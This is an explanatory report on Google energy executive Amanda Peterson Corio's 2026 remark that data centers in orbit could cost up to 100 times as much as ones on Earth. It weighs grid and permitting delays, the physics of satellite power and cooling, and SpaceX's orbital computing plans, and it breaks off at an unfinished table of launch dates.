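# The Google energy chief's 2026 estimate that data centers in space cost up to 100 times more than on Earth

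## What Amanda Peterson Corio said, and what a data center in space is

An orbital data center is a satellite, or a group of linked satellites, that runs computing work on solar power. Only small test versions exist so far. The start-up Starcloud put one Nvidia AI chip into orbit in late 2025, according to TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?*. *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Google launched a test satellite on October 1, 2026, and plans a year of experiments with it. SpaceX and others want to do a large share of the world's AI computing in space.

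In late October 2026 Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's global head of data center energy, gave a reason to doubt those plans when she said that an orbital data center could be up to 100 times as expensive as one on the ground. Her advice to the industry was "Let's explore all the terrestrial options before we go extraterrestrial." Her figure is a cost multiple, the cost of a unit of computing capacity in orbit divided by the cost of the same unit on Earth.

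Corio manages power procurement, energy policy and the building of energy infrastructure for Google's data centers worldwide, according to an older profile, DatacenterDynamics' *Amanda Peterson Corio*. A more recent biography, Milken Institute's *Amanda Peterson Corio*, adds that her team designs supply contracts for very large users of power and backs newer sources such as advanced nuclear and enhanced geothermal plants. She previously worked in finance for employers including Merrill Lynch, Macquarie Infrastructure Company and General Electric's energy finance arm, according to DataCentre Magazine's *Top 100 Women 2026* (2026).

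So she is well placed to know what it costs to power a data center on the ground, which is part of the total cost on Earth. The cost of a data center in space is further from her field. Travis Beals leads Suncatcher, Google's orbital project, and none of her profiles mentions work on satellites or rockets. The options she wants the industry to explore first are also the ones her own team works on.

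### The wording, the date and the sources

Both remarks reached the public through The Information's *Google Energy Chief*. The Information is a subscription technology news site that also hosts the WTF Summit, the conference for women in tech, media and finance where Corio spoke. All but the first lines of the report are behind a paywall, and most of what circulates about the talk comes from outlets that relay the report. The first lines quote Corio's advice about terrestrial options directly, but "up to 100 times as much" is the reporter's paraphrase, preceded by a "could" that the headline omits.

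Corio gave 100 as the maximum rather than the typical multiple, so a study that finds a multiple of 3 or 10 doesn't refute her. A better objection would be that no realistic assumptions produce a multiple near 100. The published accounts also don't give the year the figure applies to. This is a serious gap, because most forecasts of cheap computing in orbit depend on launch prices that aren't available yet.

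Corio very probably spoke on October 27 or 28, 2026. Those dates for the summit come from allai.events' *The Information's 2026 WTF Summit*, a third party's listing from before the event. Corio is not among the listed speakers, so the listing is weaker evidence for the date of her session than for the date of the summit. The Information's report was online by Sunday, November 1, and dated the remark to "this week", which fits the summit's dates. Other outlets repeated "this week" in their own reports on November 2 and 3, so their readers could easily think she made the remark a few days later than she did.

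The fullest report of Corio's remarks is in Chinese, in Sing Tao's (星島日報) *太空數據中心成本 「最高可達地面100倍 」* (2026). It quotes more of her words, but in translation, without the original English. She found the idea "very interesting" but the technology nowhere near ready. She described the cost of launching computing hardware into orbit as "extremely high", up to 100 times the cost of building on the ground. The financial news service Cailian Press (财联社) reported the same statement about launch costs in a one-sentence flash, *谷歌：把计算硬件送入轨道的发射成本“极其高昂”* (2026), which quotes only the words "extremely high".

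In the Chinese version, launch alone costs up to 100 times as much as construction on the ground, whereas in The Information's opening line, the whole data center costs up to 100 times as much in space as on Earth. Corio may have made one remark that two reporters shortened differently, and the two ratios might be close if launch makes up most of the cost. But nobody has published a transcript that shows which one she meant.

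The Chinese reports also say that operators would find it hard to maintain and upgrade equipment in orbit, but Corio may not have said this. A brief from the news site Jiemian (界面), *谷歌高管：太空数据中心成本最高或为地面设施100倍* (2026), puts the point in the same sentence as the cost figure, as though both were hers. The longer text from 星島日報 (Sing Tao), which is the better guide here, places it between two of her quotations without naming a speaker, so it reads as the newspaper's own comment.

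The Indian newspaper Free Press Journal makes a similar mistake in *Space-Based Data Centres Could Cost Up To 100 Times More* (2026). It says Corio called her own remark a "reality check", but the phrase came from The Information's reporter. The same article cites an expert from NPR's coverage of the Google launch, who thought that working in orbit multiplies the cost and complexity of jobs such as servicing hardware by 10, maybe 100. The expert was discussing a different matter some weeks before Corio's talk, and no evidence links the two numbers. TechRadar also paraphrases Corio as saying in the talk that permits and grid studies, rather than a shortage of power, hold back American data centers.

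No calculation behind the figure is publicly known. Nobody has reported which satellite Corio had in mind, what launch price she assumed, or whether her total includes the chips. She may have been citing an internal estimate or just giving the conference audience a round number. Investors still converted the figure into dollars per gigawatt within days.

### The parts of an orbital data center

Engineers have so far designed orbital data centers as fairly conventional satellites. EETOP's *谷歌TPU成功上天* (2026), a Chinese electronics site's summary of Google's design paper, describes separate units for computing, power and cooling, mounted on a satellite platform. The platform points the satellite, holds it in its orbit and distributes electricity.

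Solar panels supply that electricity. Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,360 watts to each square meter facing the sun. A panel that converts a quarter of this produces 340 watts per square meter, so each kilowatt for the chips requires about three square meters of panel. The chips are the same kinds used on the ground, either Nvidia's processors or, in Google's case, its own AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU).

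Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. On Earth, air or water carries the heat away. Space has neither, so a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. 快科技's *谷歌开始部署太空算力TPU* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, treats this as the hardest engineering problem. The satellite needs radiators, large panels that give off infrared light. The heat a radiator can shed rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so an ideal surface sheds about 420 watts per square meter at 20°C and about 700 at 60°C. Hotter radiators can be smaller and lighter, but the chips must stay hotter than the radiator for heat to flow outward, and chips can withstand only limited temperatures.

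One satellite can carry only a small part of a large data center. Big AI models run on many chips at once, and the chips constantly exchange data. Optical fiber connects them in a building, but in orbit they would be connected by laser beams between neighboring satellites. For the beams to carry enough data, the satellites would have to fly much closer together than those in any existing constellation. Google's idea is a cluster of roughly 80 satellites about 400 miles up, according to Government Technology's *Where besides Earth does Google want to put AI data centers?*. A separate radio or laser link would carry users' requests up to the cluster and the answers back down.

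The favored orbit for a data center in space is a dawn-dusk orbit. A satellite in an ordinary low orbit circles the Earth in a little over 90 minutes and can spend more than a third of that time in the planet's shadow. It would need heavy batteries to keep its chips running in the dark, and over 50% more solar panel area to charge them. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit flies nearly over the poles and follows the line between day and night, so the Sun stays off to one side and the Earth rarely blocks it.

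The orbit can keep that alignment all year because the Earth bulges at the equator, and the pull of the bulge slowly turns the plane of the orbit. If the Earth were perfectly round, the plane would stay fixed relative to the stars, and within three months the satellite would be passing over places where it was noon or midnight instead. At the right altitude and tilt, the plane turns just under one degree a day, the same rate at which the Earth moves around the Sun. Engineers call such orbits sun-synchronous, and Google's test satellite is in one, Free Press Journal reported.

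### Kilowatts, gigawatts and two kinds of cost

The industry measures data centers by electrical power, in kilowatts (kW) or gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is a million kilowatts. IT power is the portion that reaches the computing equipment. Google's test satellite generates about 1 kW, enough to run one of its four TPUs at a time. A large AI campus of the kind now being built draws 1 GW. The Information has called a grid connection of that capacity "city-size". Fortune (2025) cited International Energy Agency estimates that some AI data centers use as much electricity as 100,000 homes, and that some of the largest under construction could use 20 times as much.

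An operator would need ten thousand 100 kW satellites, each a hundred times as powerful as Google's, to match the power of one such campus. Comparing the two by power works only if the chips in orbit run for as much of the day as the chips on the ground. According to TechRadar, Google's satellite can compute for only about 20 minutes per session, so it does far less computing per kilowatt than a data center that runs continuously.

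Infrastructure cost covers everything except the computing hardware. On Earth that means buildings, power supply and cooling, and in orbit it means the spacecraft and its launch. Full cost also includes the computing hardware, such as chips. If that hardware costs about the same in both places, the ratio of cost in space to cost on Earth is closer to one for full cost than for infrastructure cost.

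Including computing hardware in the comparison can cut the cost multiple by more than half. Let *E* be the infrastructure cost of one kilowatt on Earth, *S* the infrastructure cost of one kilowatt in space, and *C* the cost of the computing hardware that uses it. The multiple for infrastructure alone is *S*/*E*, and the multiple for full cost is (*S* + *C*)/(*E* + *C*). Suppose, for illustration, that the hardware costs twice as much as the infrastructure on Earth, so that *E* is 1 and *C* is 2. If infrastructure costs 100 times as much in orbit as on the ground, the full-cost multiple is 102 divided by 3, or 34. If it costs 10 times as much, the full-cost multiple is 4. For the full cost to be 100 times as high in space, the spacecraft and launch would have to cost 298 times as much as the buildings, power supply and cooling they replace.

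Costs are also harder to compare because they fall at different times. An operator on Earth pays for electricity every month, while a satellite's owner pays for most of its power supply in advance, by buying and launching the solar panels. Analysts can account for this by spreading the cost of a satellite over its years of service. According to EETOP, Google's researchers did something similar for launch costs alone, comparing the yearly cost of launching a satellite with what an operator on Earth spends on power for its servers. That comparison leaves out the price of the satellite, the building on the ground and the chips in both places.

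## The case for using Earth's options first

Corio's case against going to space starts from her view that the United States has enough power and that permits and grid studies cause the delays. If she is right, the obstacles are rules, queues and local consent, which governments, utilities and developers can change without a new rocket. An industry with cheap remedies should try them before buying a very expensive one. Nobody has reported Corio saying outright that the obstacles are fixable, but her advice to explore the terrestrial options first makes little sense unless they are.

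The argument would still hold if the cost multiple were far below 100. In the earlier illustration, infrastructure on Earth costs 1 and the computing hardware costs 2. If an operator had to spend twice as much on buildings, power and cooling to get around every obstacle on the ground, its full cost would rise from 3 to 4. An orbital data center at only three times the original full cost would cost 9.

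### Whether there is enough power

Gallucci reported in *Inside the data-center energy race with Google and Microsoft* that American data centers used 176 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2023, 4.4% of the national total. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projects 325 to 580 TWh for 2028, which would raise their average power draw from 20 GW to between 37 and 66 GW. The consultancy Grid Strategies expects total US electricity demand to grow by 32% in five years, with data centers responsible for more than half of the growth, according to E&E News' *Google boosts grid flexibility in South and Midwest*.

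In a March 2026 post on Google's blog, *Supporting the White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, Corio described the problem differently. She called energy "the biggest constraint to growth" and wrote that the country had to increase its supply dramatically. Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, told the energy news outlet Latitude Media (2026) that "Energy is a limiter" and that he didn't expect a surplus in the next few years. According to Canary Media's *Google's new plan to keep its data centers from stressing the grid*, most experts agree that data centers' demand for electricity exceeds what the system can supply.

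Peak demand helps reconcile these statements. Utilities size their plants and lines for the few hours a year when customers use the most power, typically on a very hot afternoon or a freezing morning, so some of that equipment sits idle for much of the rest of the year. A data center that cuts its consumption during those peak hours can therefore run on existing capacity. Corio's claim holds up reasonably well for data centers that can do this, but it is much weaker for those that must run at full power all year. Growth of 32% would require new power plants in any case.

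### Why a grid connection takes years

To connect a data center to the grid, a developer first applies to the local utility, stating where the data center will be, how much power it will need and how quickly its demand will grow. In 2025, Grant Public Utility District in Washington State proposed to meet with applicants before they apply and to require them to submit that growth schedule, according to Brattle's *Large Loads Interconnection Tariff Designs and State Actions* (2025).

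Engineers then add the new load to a computer model of the grid and simulate the most demanding hours. They check whether any line or transformer would overload, first with everything working and then with each major line or power plant out of service in turn. They also check that voltages stay within limits and that circuit breakers could still interrupt a fault. Where the model shows a problem, they design an upgrade and estimate its cost. The utility and the developer then sign a contract that settles who pays, and construction can begin.

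Engineers can run the grid model quickly, but each study relies on assumptions about the projects ahead in the queue, and they may have to start again if one of those projects shrinks or drops out. Many do drop out, because a developer without a tenant or financing can ask several utilities for power and see which responds first. Large transformers and breakers also take a long time to arrive, and a new transmission line requires land and permits.

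If the area is also short of generating capacity, the developer may have to wait for a power plant. American power projects built between 2018 and 2023 typically took more than four years to get from proposal to construction, compared with less than two for those built between 2000 and 2007, according to Google's December 2024 post *A new approach to data center and clean energy growth*.

Requests for power can far exceed what a utility plans for. By February 2026, the utility Ameren had signed long-term supply contracts for 2.2 GW of large new loads in Missouri, and construction agreements for 3.4 GW in total. It also had several more gigawatts under study in each of its two states, Missouri and Illinois, according to Power Magazine's *Google Pledges Power, Ratepayer Protections in $15B Missouri Data Center Expansion*. Yet its basic sales forecast assumes only 1.2 GW of new load by 2030.

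Nationally, half of planned data center projects are delayed, stalled or canceled, according to a TechRadar headline. That share depends heavily on what counts as a plan, since some of the canceled projects never had a customer. A well-prepared project can move faster. Google's planned data center in Michigan, which may use up to 1 GW, should get its first power in December 2027 and its full supply in late 2028, according to a filing the utility DTE Energy made in March 2026, about 21 months before first power. Advisor Perspectives' *Google Ties Data Center to 20-Year Power Deal, Solar Investment* (2026) reported the filing.

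Utilities have begun to shorten the queues by setting financial terms that developers with real projects can accept but speculators usually can't. Many now have a large load tariff, a separate set of prices and conditions for very big customers. In late 2025, the think tank RMI reviewed 65 existing or proposed tariffs of this kind. About a third required minimum payments for a set number of years, more than half required collateral or similar protection, and roughly half charged a fee for leaving early, Canary Media reported.

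### What shortens the wait

Demand response, in which a customer uses less power when the grid is under strain, is the remedy that needs the least construction. Google has contracted with five utilities for 1 GW of it, Power Magazine reported. Vahdat described a site giving up perhaps 20 to 40% of its capacity during the utility's worst week of the year. The utility can then build for about the 98th percentile of demand instead of the maximum, and its engineers find fewer overloads when they study the site's connection to the grid. Michael Terrell, Google's head of advanced energy, said this lets data centers connect more quickly, according to ITPro's *Google says it will pause AI data centers to help overloaded grids*.

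Data center operators traditionally promise almost uninterrupted service, so the idea would require a large concession from users. But Vahdat told Latitude Media that computing capacity is now so scarce that many would accept less reliability to get more of it. Google's internal teams very often choose twice as much capacity that works 99% of the time over a service that works 99.99% of the time, even though 99% allows for more than three and a half days of downtime a year. Google can shift work between its own sites and postpone jobs that nobody is waiting for, but a company that rents its chips to outside customers has less freedom to do so. One gigawatt is also small compared with growth of 17 to 46 GW by 2028.

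A developer can also generate power on site. Elon Musk's company xAI installed hundreds of megawatts of gas generation in Memphis, and OpenAI and Oracle placed large orders for turbines for sites in Texas, according to *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (Parrack and Moorhouse, 2026), a study from the research organization Forethought. Gas turbine manufacturers have backlogs of several years, but Parrack and Moorhouse don't think power is a fundamental limit, because factories can expand and companies willing to pay more can leave the grid and use a mix of gas, solar panels and batteries.

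Google prefers the grid because a site that makes all its own power must also provide all its own backup. Vahdat described on-site generation as a bridge that lets a data center open while the utility finishes the transmission work, which might take another year or two. According to the research firm Cleanview, nearly 2 GW of Google's data center load will start up in 2027 and 2028 on neighboring wind and solar plants, without entering the queue for large loads. Google announced that one site in Haskell County, Texas, will sit beside a new solar and battery plant.

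Batteries help by charging when power is plentiful and supplying it when demand peaks, but most can supply it for only a few hours. Google's agreement with the utility Xcel Energy in Minnesota includes a 300-megawatt battery that stores 30 gigawatt-hours. It could run at full output for 100 hours, enough to cover a four-day cold spell.

Utilities can also restring existing power lines with advanced conductors, which can add capacity within months at about half the cost of a new line, according to Google's *Powering our data centers the right way*. Corio wrote in her March post that such conductors can double the amount of power a line carries.

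The last remedy is for the data center's owner to pay for upgrades early, so that the utility doesn't risk its other customers' money on a project that may never open. According to JD Supra's *CPUC Weighs Cost Recovery for Interconnection of Large Load, Including Data Centers*, customers with smaller connections in California pay the estimated cost in advance and get refunds later based on how much electricity they use. Early payment settles the dispute over money, but it won't make a transformer arrive sooner unless the utility was waiting for the money to order it.

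### What Google pays for and what it discloses

Corio cited Google's own practices as evidence that the problems facing data centers on Earth can be solved. According to TechRadar, she said Google prepays for grid upgrades over 15 to 20 years in more than nine states.

The public record supports the substance of this claim better than it supports the word "prepays". Google usually uses what it calls a capacity commitment framework, under which a customer is charged based on the power it requested, even if it uses less. Power Magazine reported that the version Missouri's regulator approved in November 2025 requires contracts of 12 to 17 years, collateral equal to two years of minimum bills, and a monthly demand charge of at least 80%. Under those terms, a company guarantees its payments in advance but makes most of them monthly.

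In California, Google comes closer to real prepayment. It will design and build some of the grid facilities for a site and then hand them to the utility PG&E, according to a document from the state regulator, the CPUC.

The claimed number of states is plausible but hard to confirm. Google has signed long-term commitments or special supply deals in Missouri, Indiana, Michigan, Minnesota, Nevada and California. Latitude Media's *Can Colorado create a clean transition tariff for the load growth era* reports that the Colorado utility's proposed tariff includes Google's framework. In Pennsylvania, Google has urged the regulator to require deposits and collateral. Neither Corio's March post nor Google's *Partnering with communities across America to power innovation responsibly* lists the states. The contract lengths roughly fit the claim, since Missouri's minimum terms start below 15 years and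 the Michigan contract runs for 20.

Google also promises to pay for all the power it uses and any new infrastructure "directly driven" by its growth. Several Senate Democrats disputed such promises in an October 2026 report on Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. They wrote that the companies don't pay the full cost of the grid expansion they need (Huamani, 2026, *It's impossible to build without them*, Associated Press).

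Both sides may be describing the same bills. Google should clearly pay for a cable that serves only its data center, but it is harder to decide who should pay for a regional transmission line that also serves homes. In its Pennsylvania filing, Google agreed that large users should pay the connection costs that benefit only them and contribute to wider upgrades when they are the main beneficiary. Other customers could still pay part of the cost of a line that nobody would have built without data centers.

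Corio's next example was that Google posts restoration bonds, which are financial guarantees that pay for clearing and repairing a site if its owner abandons it. Her March post and Google's energy policy page don't mention these bonds, so for now her statement is the only source for the claim.

She also said that Google has stopped using nondisclosure agreements with local governments, which she presented as a mark of a responsible developer. Huamani reported on October 22, less than a week before Corio's talk, that Google had said the same publicly. Cooter (2026) reports in *Hyperscalers allow more scrutiny of controversial data center plans* that Microsoft announced its own change in March and Google followed. The practice was therefore very new at Google when Corio spoke.

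Google told senators in a letter published by Senator Warren's office that its agreements with utilities are mostly confidential, although regulators can review the prices. Reporters received an agreement between Google and a water and sewer authority near Atlanta with page after page blacked out, according to WSB-TV's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google pledge more transparency on data center* (2026).

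### Who causes the local opposition

Corio blamed much of the backlash on newer, less experienced developers, without naming any. She has some reason to, since a speculative developer may have no tenant, little money for local improvements and no plan to stay. If such companies cause most of the anger, better conduct and stricter tariffs should reduce it and make permits easier to get.

But established companies also meet resistance. TechRadar gave Oracle as an example, and critics attacked Meta in July 2026 for the secrecy around its Hyperion project in Louisiana, according to Cooter. The two groups are also harder to tell apart than Corio suggested. Critics and other developers told the Associated Press that large technology companies have often hidden behind a code name while a local developer dealt with the town. Residents may therefore have blamed a small developer for a large company's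 plan.

By the fall of 2026, opposition was also too widespread to blame on a few clumsy newcomers. Public Citizen's *The Secret Data Center Buildout* (2026) reports that seven in ten Americans oppose AI data centers in their own communities, though the group campaigns against the industry's secrecy. Some local governments have temporarily halted new permits, and others are considering outright bans. Amazon's cloud division has warned of 100 proposed bans, according to another TechRadar headline. Many of these proposals will fail, but Huamani reported that community opposition has become a bottleneck by blocking municipal permits.

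Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Google pledges millions in local taxes and STEM grants for Wyoming project* that voters then rejected data centers in the November midterm elections. Google still went ahead with a $17 billion campus in Wyoming, where it promised to use air cooling to protect the local water supply and to pay in full for its power.

Wyoming is good evidence for Corio's view. The United States has thousands of local governments, and if one refuses a developer, the developer can try another. Some communities also accept a data center if the developer pays them or meets certain conditions. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Guide to Better Data Center Policy for Local Governments* (2026) analyzes eight such signed agreements. Opposition on this scale makes sites scarcer, more expensive and slower to develop, but developers can still find places to build.

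### What avoiding the delay is worth

Supporters of orbital computing can fully accept Corio's diagnosis and draw the opposite conclusion. Engineers could solve a shortage of electricity, but if the real constraint is politics, a company can pay every bill, publish every contract and still lose the vote. While a project on Earth waits, its owner earns nothing from it. A satellite also needs government approval, but no town council has to agree to it. In an interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Starcloud chief executive Philip Johnston gave the limits on building new energy projects on Earth as the main reason to go to space.

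SpaceX's chief financial officer told investors in October 2026 that new computing capacity pays for itself in under a year at current rental rates, TechRadar reported. A contract between Google and SpaceX allows a rough check of that claim. Google will pay $920 million a month, or $11 billion a year, for about 110,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis, according to Rallies' *Google commits 920M monthly to SpaceX AI compute* (2026), an investment site's summary. If each chip and its share of the other equipment draw 1.5 to 2 kW, the revenue would be $50 billion to $67 billion per gigawatt per year. Electricity for a gigawatt costs less than $1 billion a year at ordinary industrial prices, a small fraction of that revenue.

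If a gigawatt on the ground has a full cost of $50 billion, the figure behind one investor's reading of Corio's estimate, and an orbital data center could open two years sooner, the orbital one would earn $100 billion at the lower revenue before the terrestrial one opened. If the owner on the ground never makes up those two years, an orbital operator could spend $150 billion on the same capacity and do as well as the owner on the ground. That is 3 times the full cost on the ground, or 3.7 times at the higher revenue. The break-even multiple is one plus the ratio of the delay to the payback period. Since the chips cost the same in both places, the spacecraft and launch could cost about 7 times as much as the infrastructure they replace, using the earlier proportions.

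This calculation overstates the case for orbit, because a data center that opens late usually still runs its chips for their full life. Suppose chips last five years in either place, rents stay level and capital costs 10% a year. Opening two years early then only brings the income forward, which justifies a multiple of about 1.5. The multiple rises back toward 3 if rents fall quickly, because the first years then bring in most of the income.

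Even a permanent ban on data centers on Earth would not justify paying 100 times as much to put them in space. To avoid a loss, an operator could spend no more than the satellites earn in their lifetime. At the lower revenue figure, that is $250 billion per gigawatt over five years, or 5 times the cost on Earth, before interest. Only much higher rents or much longer-lasting hardware would raise that limit.

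Data centers in orbit must also be a better option than the other ways to avoid waiting for a grid connection. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey v 3.0* (2026) describes data centers as "relatively price-insensitive" customers, so their owners can also afford expensive power on Earth.

Satellites also cannot save anyone two years today. Parrack and Moorhouse take the technology seriously but think orbital data centers are unlikely to provide a meaningful share of computing before 2030. A developer who joined a four-year queue at the end of 2026 would have grid power by the end of 2030.

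## The case for moving computing to orbit

Supporters of orbital data centers want to escape the permits and waits for grid connections that delay sites on Earth. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit also runs without fuel or cooling water and needs little battery storage. If a factory can build thousands of identical satellites, growth depends mainly on how much mass rockets can lift each year.

SpaceX has made this case to both regulators and customers. In its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), a reply to objectors, the company promised to use "abundant solar energy and radiative cooling". Its product page, *STARMIND*, calls satellites the fastest way to add computing capacity because power is getting harder to find on Earth. Most of the disagreement is about the forecasts of cost, launch rates and how soon growth on Earth will stall, rather than the claims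 about sunlight and heat, which are matters of physics.

### Sunlight and what it could save

Above the atmosphere, a square meter that always faces the Sun receives about 11,900 kilowatt-hours of sunlight a year. On Earth, night, clouds and a low sun reduce this to roughly 1,500 for a panel at a moderately sunny site in the middle latitudes, an eighth as much, and about 2,400 for one in a good desert, a fifth as much. Supporters who claim "up to eight times" the energy can therefore be right, as can Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, who said "about five times more power" in a February 2026 podcast interview reported in TechCrunch's *Elon Musk is getting serious about orbital data centers*.

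Musk also said that satellites need no batteries, which would make solar power in space about ten times cheaper than on Earth, according to Slashdot's *Musk Predicts SpaceX Will Launch More AI Compute Per Year*. He is nearly right about the batteries, but at 600 km, roughly where SpaceX's first design would fly, a dawn-dusk orbit still passes through the Earth's shadow for about three months a year, for up to 20 minutes per circuit. A satellite must either carry batteries for those minutes or pause its chips and lose a few percent of the year's computing. A dawn-dusk orbit above about 1,400 km avoids the shadow entirely, but radiation is stronger there.

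The claim about cost is weaker. Musk compared solar power in space with solar power on Earth, but operators on Earth can also use the grid or burn gas. Power is also only one of a data center's costs, as TechCrunch pointed out.

Even free power and free buildings would cut the total by less than half. By the earlier figure, a gigawatt on the ground costs $50 billion, two thirds of it for computing hardware, and five years of electricity adds $5 billion. If spacecraft and launch cost nothing, an operator in orbit would still pay $33 billion for the hardware, 40% less than the $55 billion on the ground. Real spacecraft and launches would use up some or all of that saving. With the same hardware, the cost multiple could therefore never fall much below 0.6, but it has no comparable upper limit.

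Musk thinks the hardware will get cheaper as well. In August 2026 he wrote that the Nvidia system for SpaceX's satellites was "significantly simpler, lower cost, denser and lighter than a traditional rack" (quoted in Ehsan, 2026, *Musk Says Nvidia Data Centers Hit Orbit in 2027*). He gave no price, and chips make up most of the cost of such a rack. An operator needs those chips whether the data center is on Earth or in orbit.

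The investment bank Morgan Stanley, which recommends SpaceX's shares, argues more convincingly that orbit's main advantage is the scale and speed of expansion rather than matching costs on Earth, according to 赵, in *认为“SpaceX被低估”，大摩预测“2040年收入达3.5万亿美元*, a Chinese summary of the bank's report. The bank points out that customers already pay a large premium for big groups of advanced chips they can use immediately. This is the argument about delay again, and under the previous section's assumptions it could justify paying about 1.5 to 3 times the cost on Earth.

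### SpaceX's satellite

SpaceX's first design, a satellite called AI1, would measure 70 meters across its solar panels, slightly more than the wingspan of a Boeing 747-8, and stand 20 meters high. Musk presented it in June 2026 as a "draft version" with 120 kW of average computing power and 150 kW at peak, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026). Ehsan reported that by late August the figures had risen to 175 kW and 250 kW, and that the design included a version of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack-sized system that links 72 AI chips.

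SpaceX hasn't published the satellite's mass. Its product page gives 70 kW per ton, which would make the June version weigh about two tons. That is very light for a spacecraft of this power, and the satellite's launch cost depends directly on whether SpaceX can achieve that mass.

SpaceX wants its 110-square-meter radiator to shed 1,400 watts per square meter, or 154 kW in total. The panel would stand edge-on to the Sun and radiate from both faces, so each face would have to emit 700 watts per square meter. An ideal surface would do that at about 60°C and a real coating at closer to 70°C, which is a plausible temperature for liquid-cooled chips. At the newer peak of 250 kW, a radiator of the same size would have to run at over 100°C, so SpaceX probably needs a bigger one.

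The design is therefore physically possible, but nobody has flown a cooling system like it for a data center. Griessel (2026) reports in *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner* that Musk has dismissed the debate about radiators as "bizarre" because SpaceX already cools 10,000 satellites in orbit. Those are Starlink internet satellites, and none has to shed close to 150 kW of heat.

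### The application for a million satellites

On January 30, 2026, SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to operate up to one million data center satellites. They would orbit at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 km and send their results to Earth through the Starlink network. Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) calculated that a million satellites would supply 120 GW at AI1's original average of 120 kW each. That is roughly two to three times the average power that American data centers are likely to draw in 2028.

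The FCC accepted SpaceX's application for review within days, as it announced in *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), and invited comments until March. Acceptance only starts the process, and in early November the agency still hadn't authorized the satellites, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX Could Add About 10 Gigawatts of Ground AI Capacity* (2026).

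The application drew about 1,500 objections, so moving computing to orbit doesn't avoid political opposition. The American Astronomical Society warned that the satellites could interfere with observations. Amazon, which is building its own satellite network, argued that SpaceX would have to replace 550 satellites a day, Ehsan reported. That rate implies a working life of five years. At two tons each, the replacements alone would fill about 11 launches of 100 tons every day.

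SpaceX also had a financial reason to announce something so large. The research firm Forrester noted in *SpaceX’s Million‑Satellite Ambition* that the application coincided with news of a merger between SpaceX and Musk's AI company xAI, ahead of a possible share sale. SpaceX bought xAI in February. Musk showed the AI1 design in June, days before the shares went on sale, and Bloomberg's *Elon Musk Shows Detailed Design of AI Data Center Satellite* (2026) described the project as driving the offering. SpaceX may also have good engineering reasons for the plan, but the size of the application is poor evidence of how many satellites it will actually launch.

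### How many launches it would take

Musk has calculated that if SpaceX launched a million tons of satellites a year and each ton supplied 100 kW, it would add 100 GW of computing a year. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that expansion on that scale would take about 10,000 launches a year, more than one an hour, according to Fortune (2026). Each launch would then have to carry about 100 tons. SpaceX's record for orbital launches in a year is 165, set in 2025.

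The rocket would be Starship, which SpaceX intends to reuse many times. Musk thinks 20 to 30 of them could make 10,000 launches a year, so each would have to fly about once a day. He compares this to airlines, which together operate more than 100,000 flights a day, though Starship, unlike an airliner, has to survive reentry from orbit before it can fly again.

Morgan Stanley is optimistic about SpaceX but expects much slower progress. Its model assumes that each Starship upper stage lasts for fewer than two flights through 2029, three in 2030 and about 43 by 2040, 赵 reported. The bank assumes 341 launches in 2030. If each carried 100 tons of AI satellites at 70 kW per ton, SpaceX would add 2.4 GW in orbit that year, less than the 3.6 GW it was already building on the ground in November 2026.

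Launch sites need land, permits and fuel too. SpaceX plans to spend $100 billion on a new spaceport in Louisiana, where rockets can fly south over the Gulf into dawn-dusk orbits that are hard to reach from its other sites. Construction should begin in 2027, with a first launch in 2029 at the earliest. Each Starship burns over 1,000 tons of liquid methane. A gas power plant burning the same amount could run the chips carried on one launch for only about a month, so the energy used to launch the satellites is a minor objection if they last for years.

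### Musk's forecast for the end of 2028

On October 31, 2026, Musk posted on X that monthly additions of orbital computing would probably overtake additions on the ground around the end of 2028 and far exceed them in 2029. He called computing on the ground trivial by comparison, according to *太空AI时代”很快到来？* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. Musk posted within days of Corio's talk, but he was replying to a financial model of SpaceX by Shaun Maguire, a partner at Sequoia Capital, which owns a large stake in SpaceX. The date in the United States may have been October 30, since IT之家's *全球首富马斯克预言：2029 年太空 AI 算力将远超地面算力* (2026) reported the post in mid-afternoon Beijing time, when it was still night in the United States.

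Several headlines turned this into a forecast that most of the world's computing would be in orbit by 2029. Musk was comparing the capacity companies add each month, which can change much faster than the total in service. Suppose SpaceX has 21 GW on the ground at the end of 2028, as Maguire assumes, and almost nothing in orbit. If it then adds 1 GW a month on the ground and 2 GW a month in orbit, its orbital capacity will take 21 months to match its capacity on the ground.

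The published accounts also don't specify whose ground capacity Musk meant. Maguire's model covers only SpaceX's ground capacity, which would be much easier to overtake than the whole industry's.

Even the easier version would require SpaceX to launch far more often than it does now. The company plans to add about 1 GW a month on the ground in 2027. To match that in orbit, it would have to launch about 5,700 satellites of 175 kW each every month. SpaceX needed almost seven years to launch its first 10,000 Starlink satellites, which are much smaller. At 70 kW per ton, the larger satellites would fill about 140 launches a month, nearly as many as SpaceX made in all of 2025. It would have to reach that rate roughly 15 months after launching its first AI1.

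Musk's other forecasts point to about the same time. In the February interview he said space would be the most economical place for AI in "36 months but probably closer to 30 months", or between August 2028 and February 2029. In August he wrote that orbital computing would probably be the only way to expand AI "sometime in 2029", because of power shortages and permits on land, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Hit Earth's Power Wall in 2029* (2026). These predictions don't support one another, since they all depend on Starship flying cheaply and very often by 2028.

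### Launch dates and the warnings to investors

Musk's latest date for the first launch is the third quarter of 2027. He gave it on November 7 at an investment conference in New York, according to *Musk targets 3Q27 launch for Nvidia-powered space data centers* (Liang, 2026). SpaceX and its executives have given several other dates.

| Date of statement in 2026 | Who gave it | First launch | Larger numbers | Reported by |
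|---|---|---|---|---|
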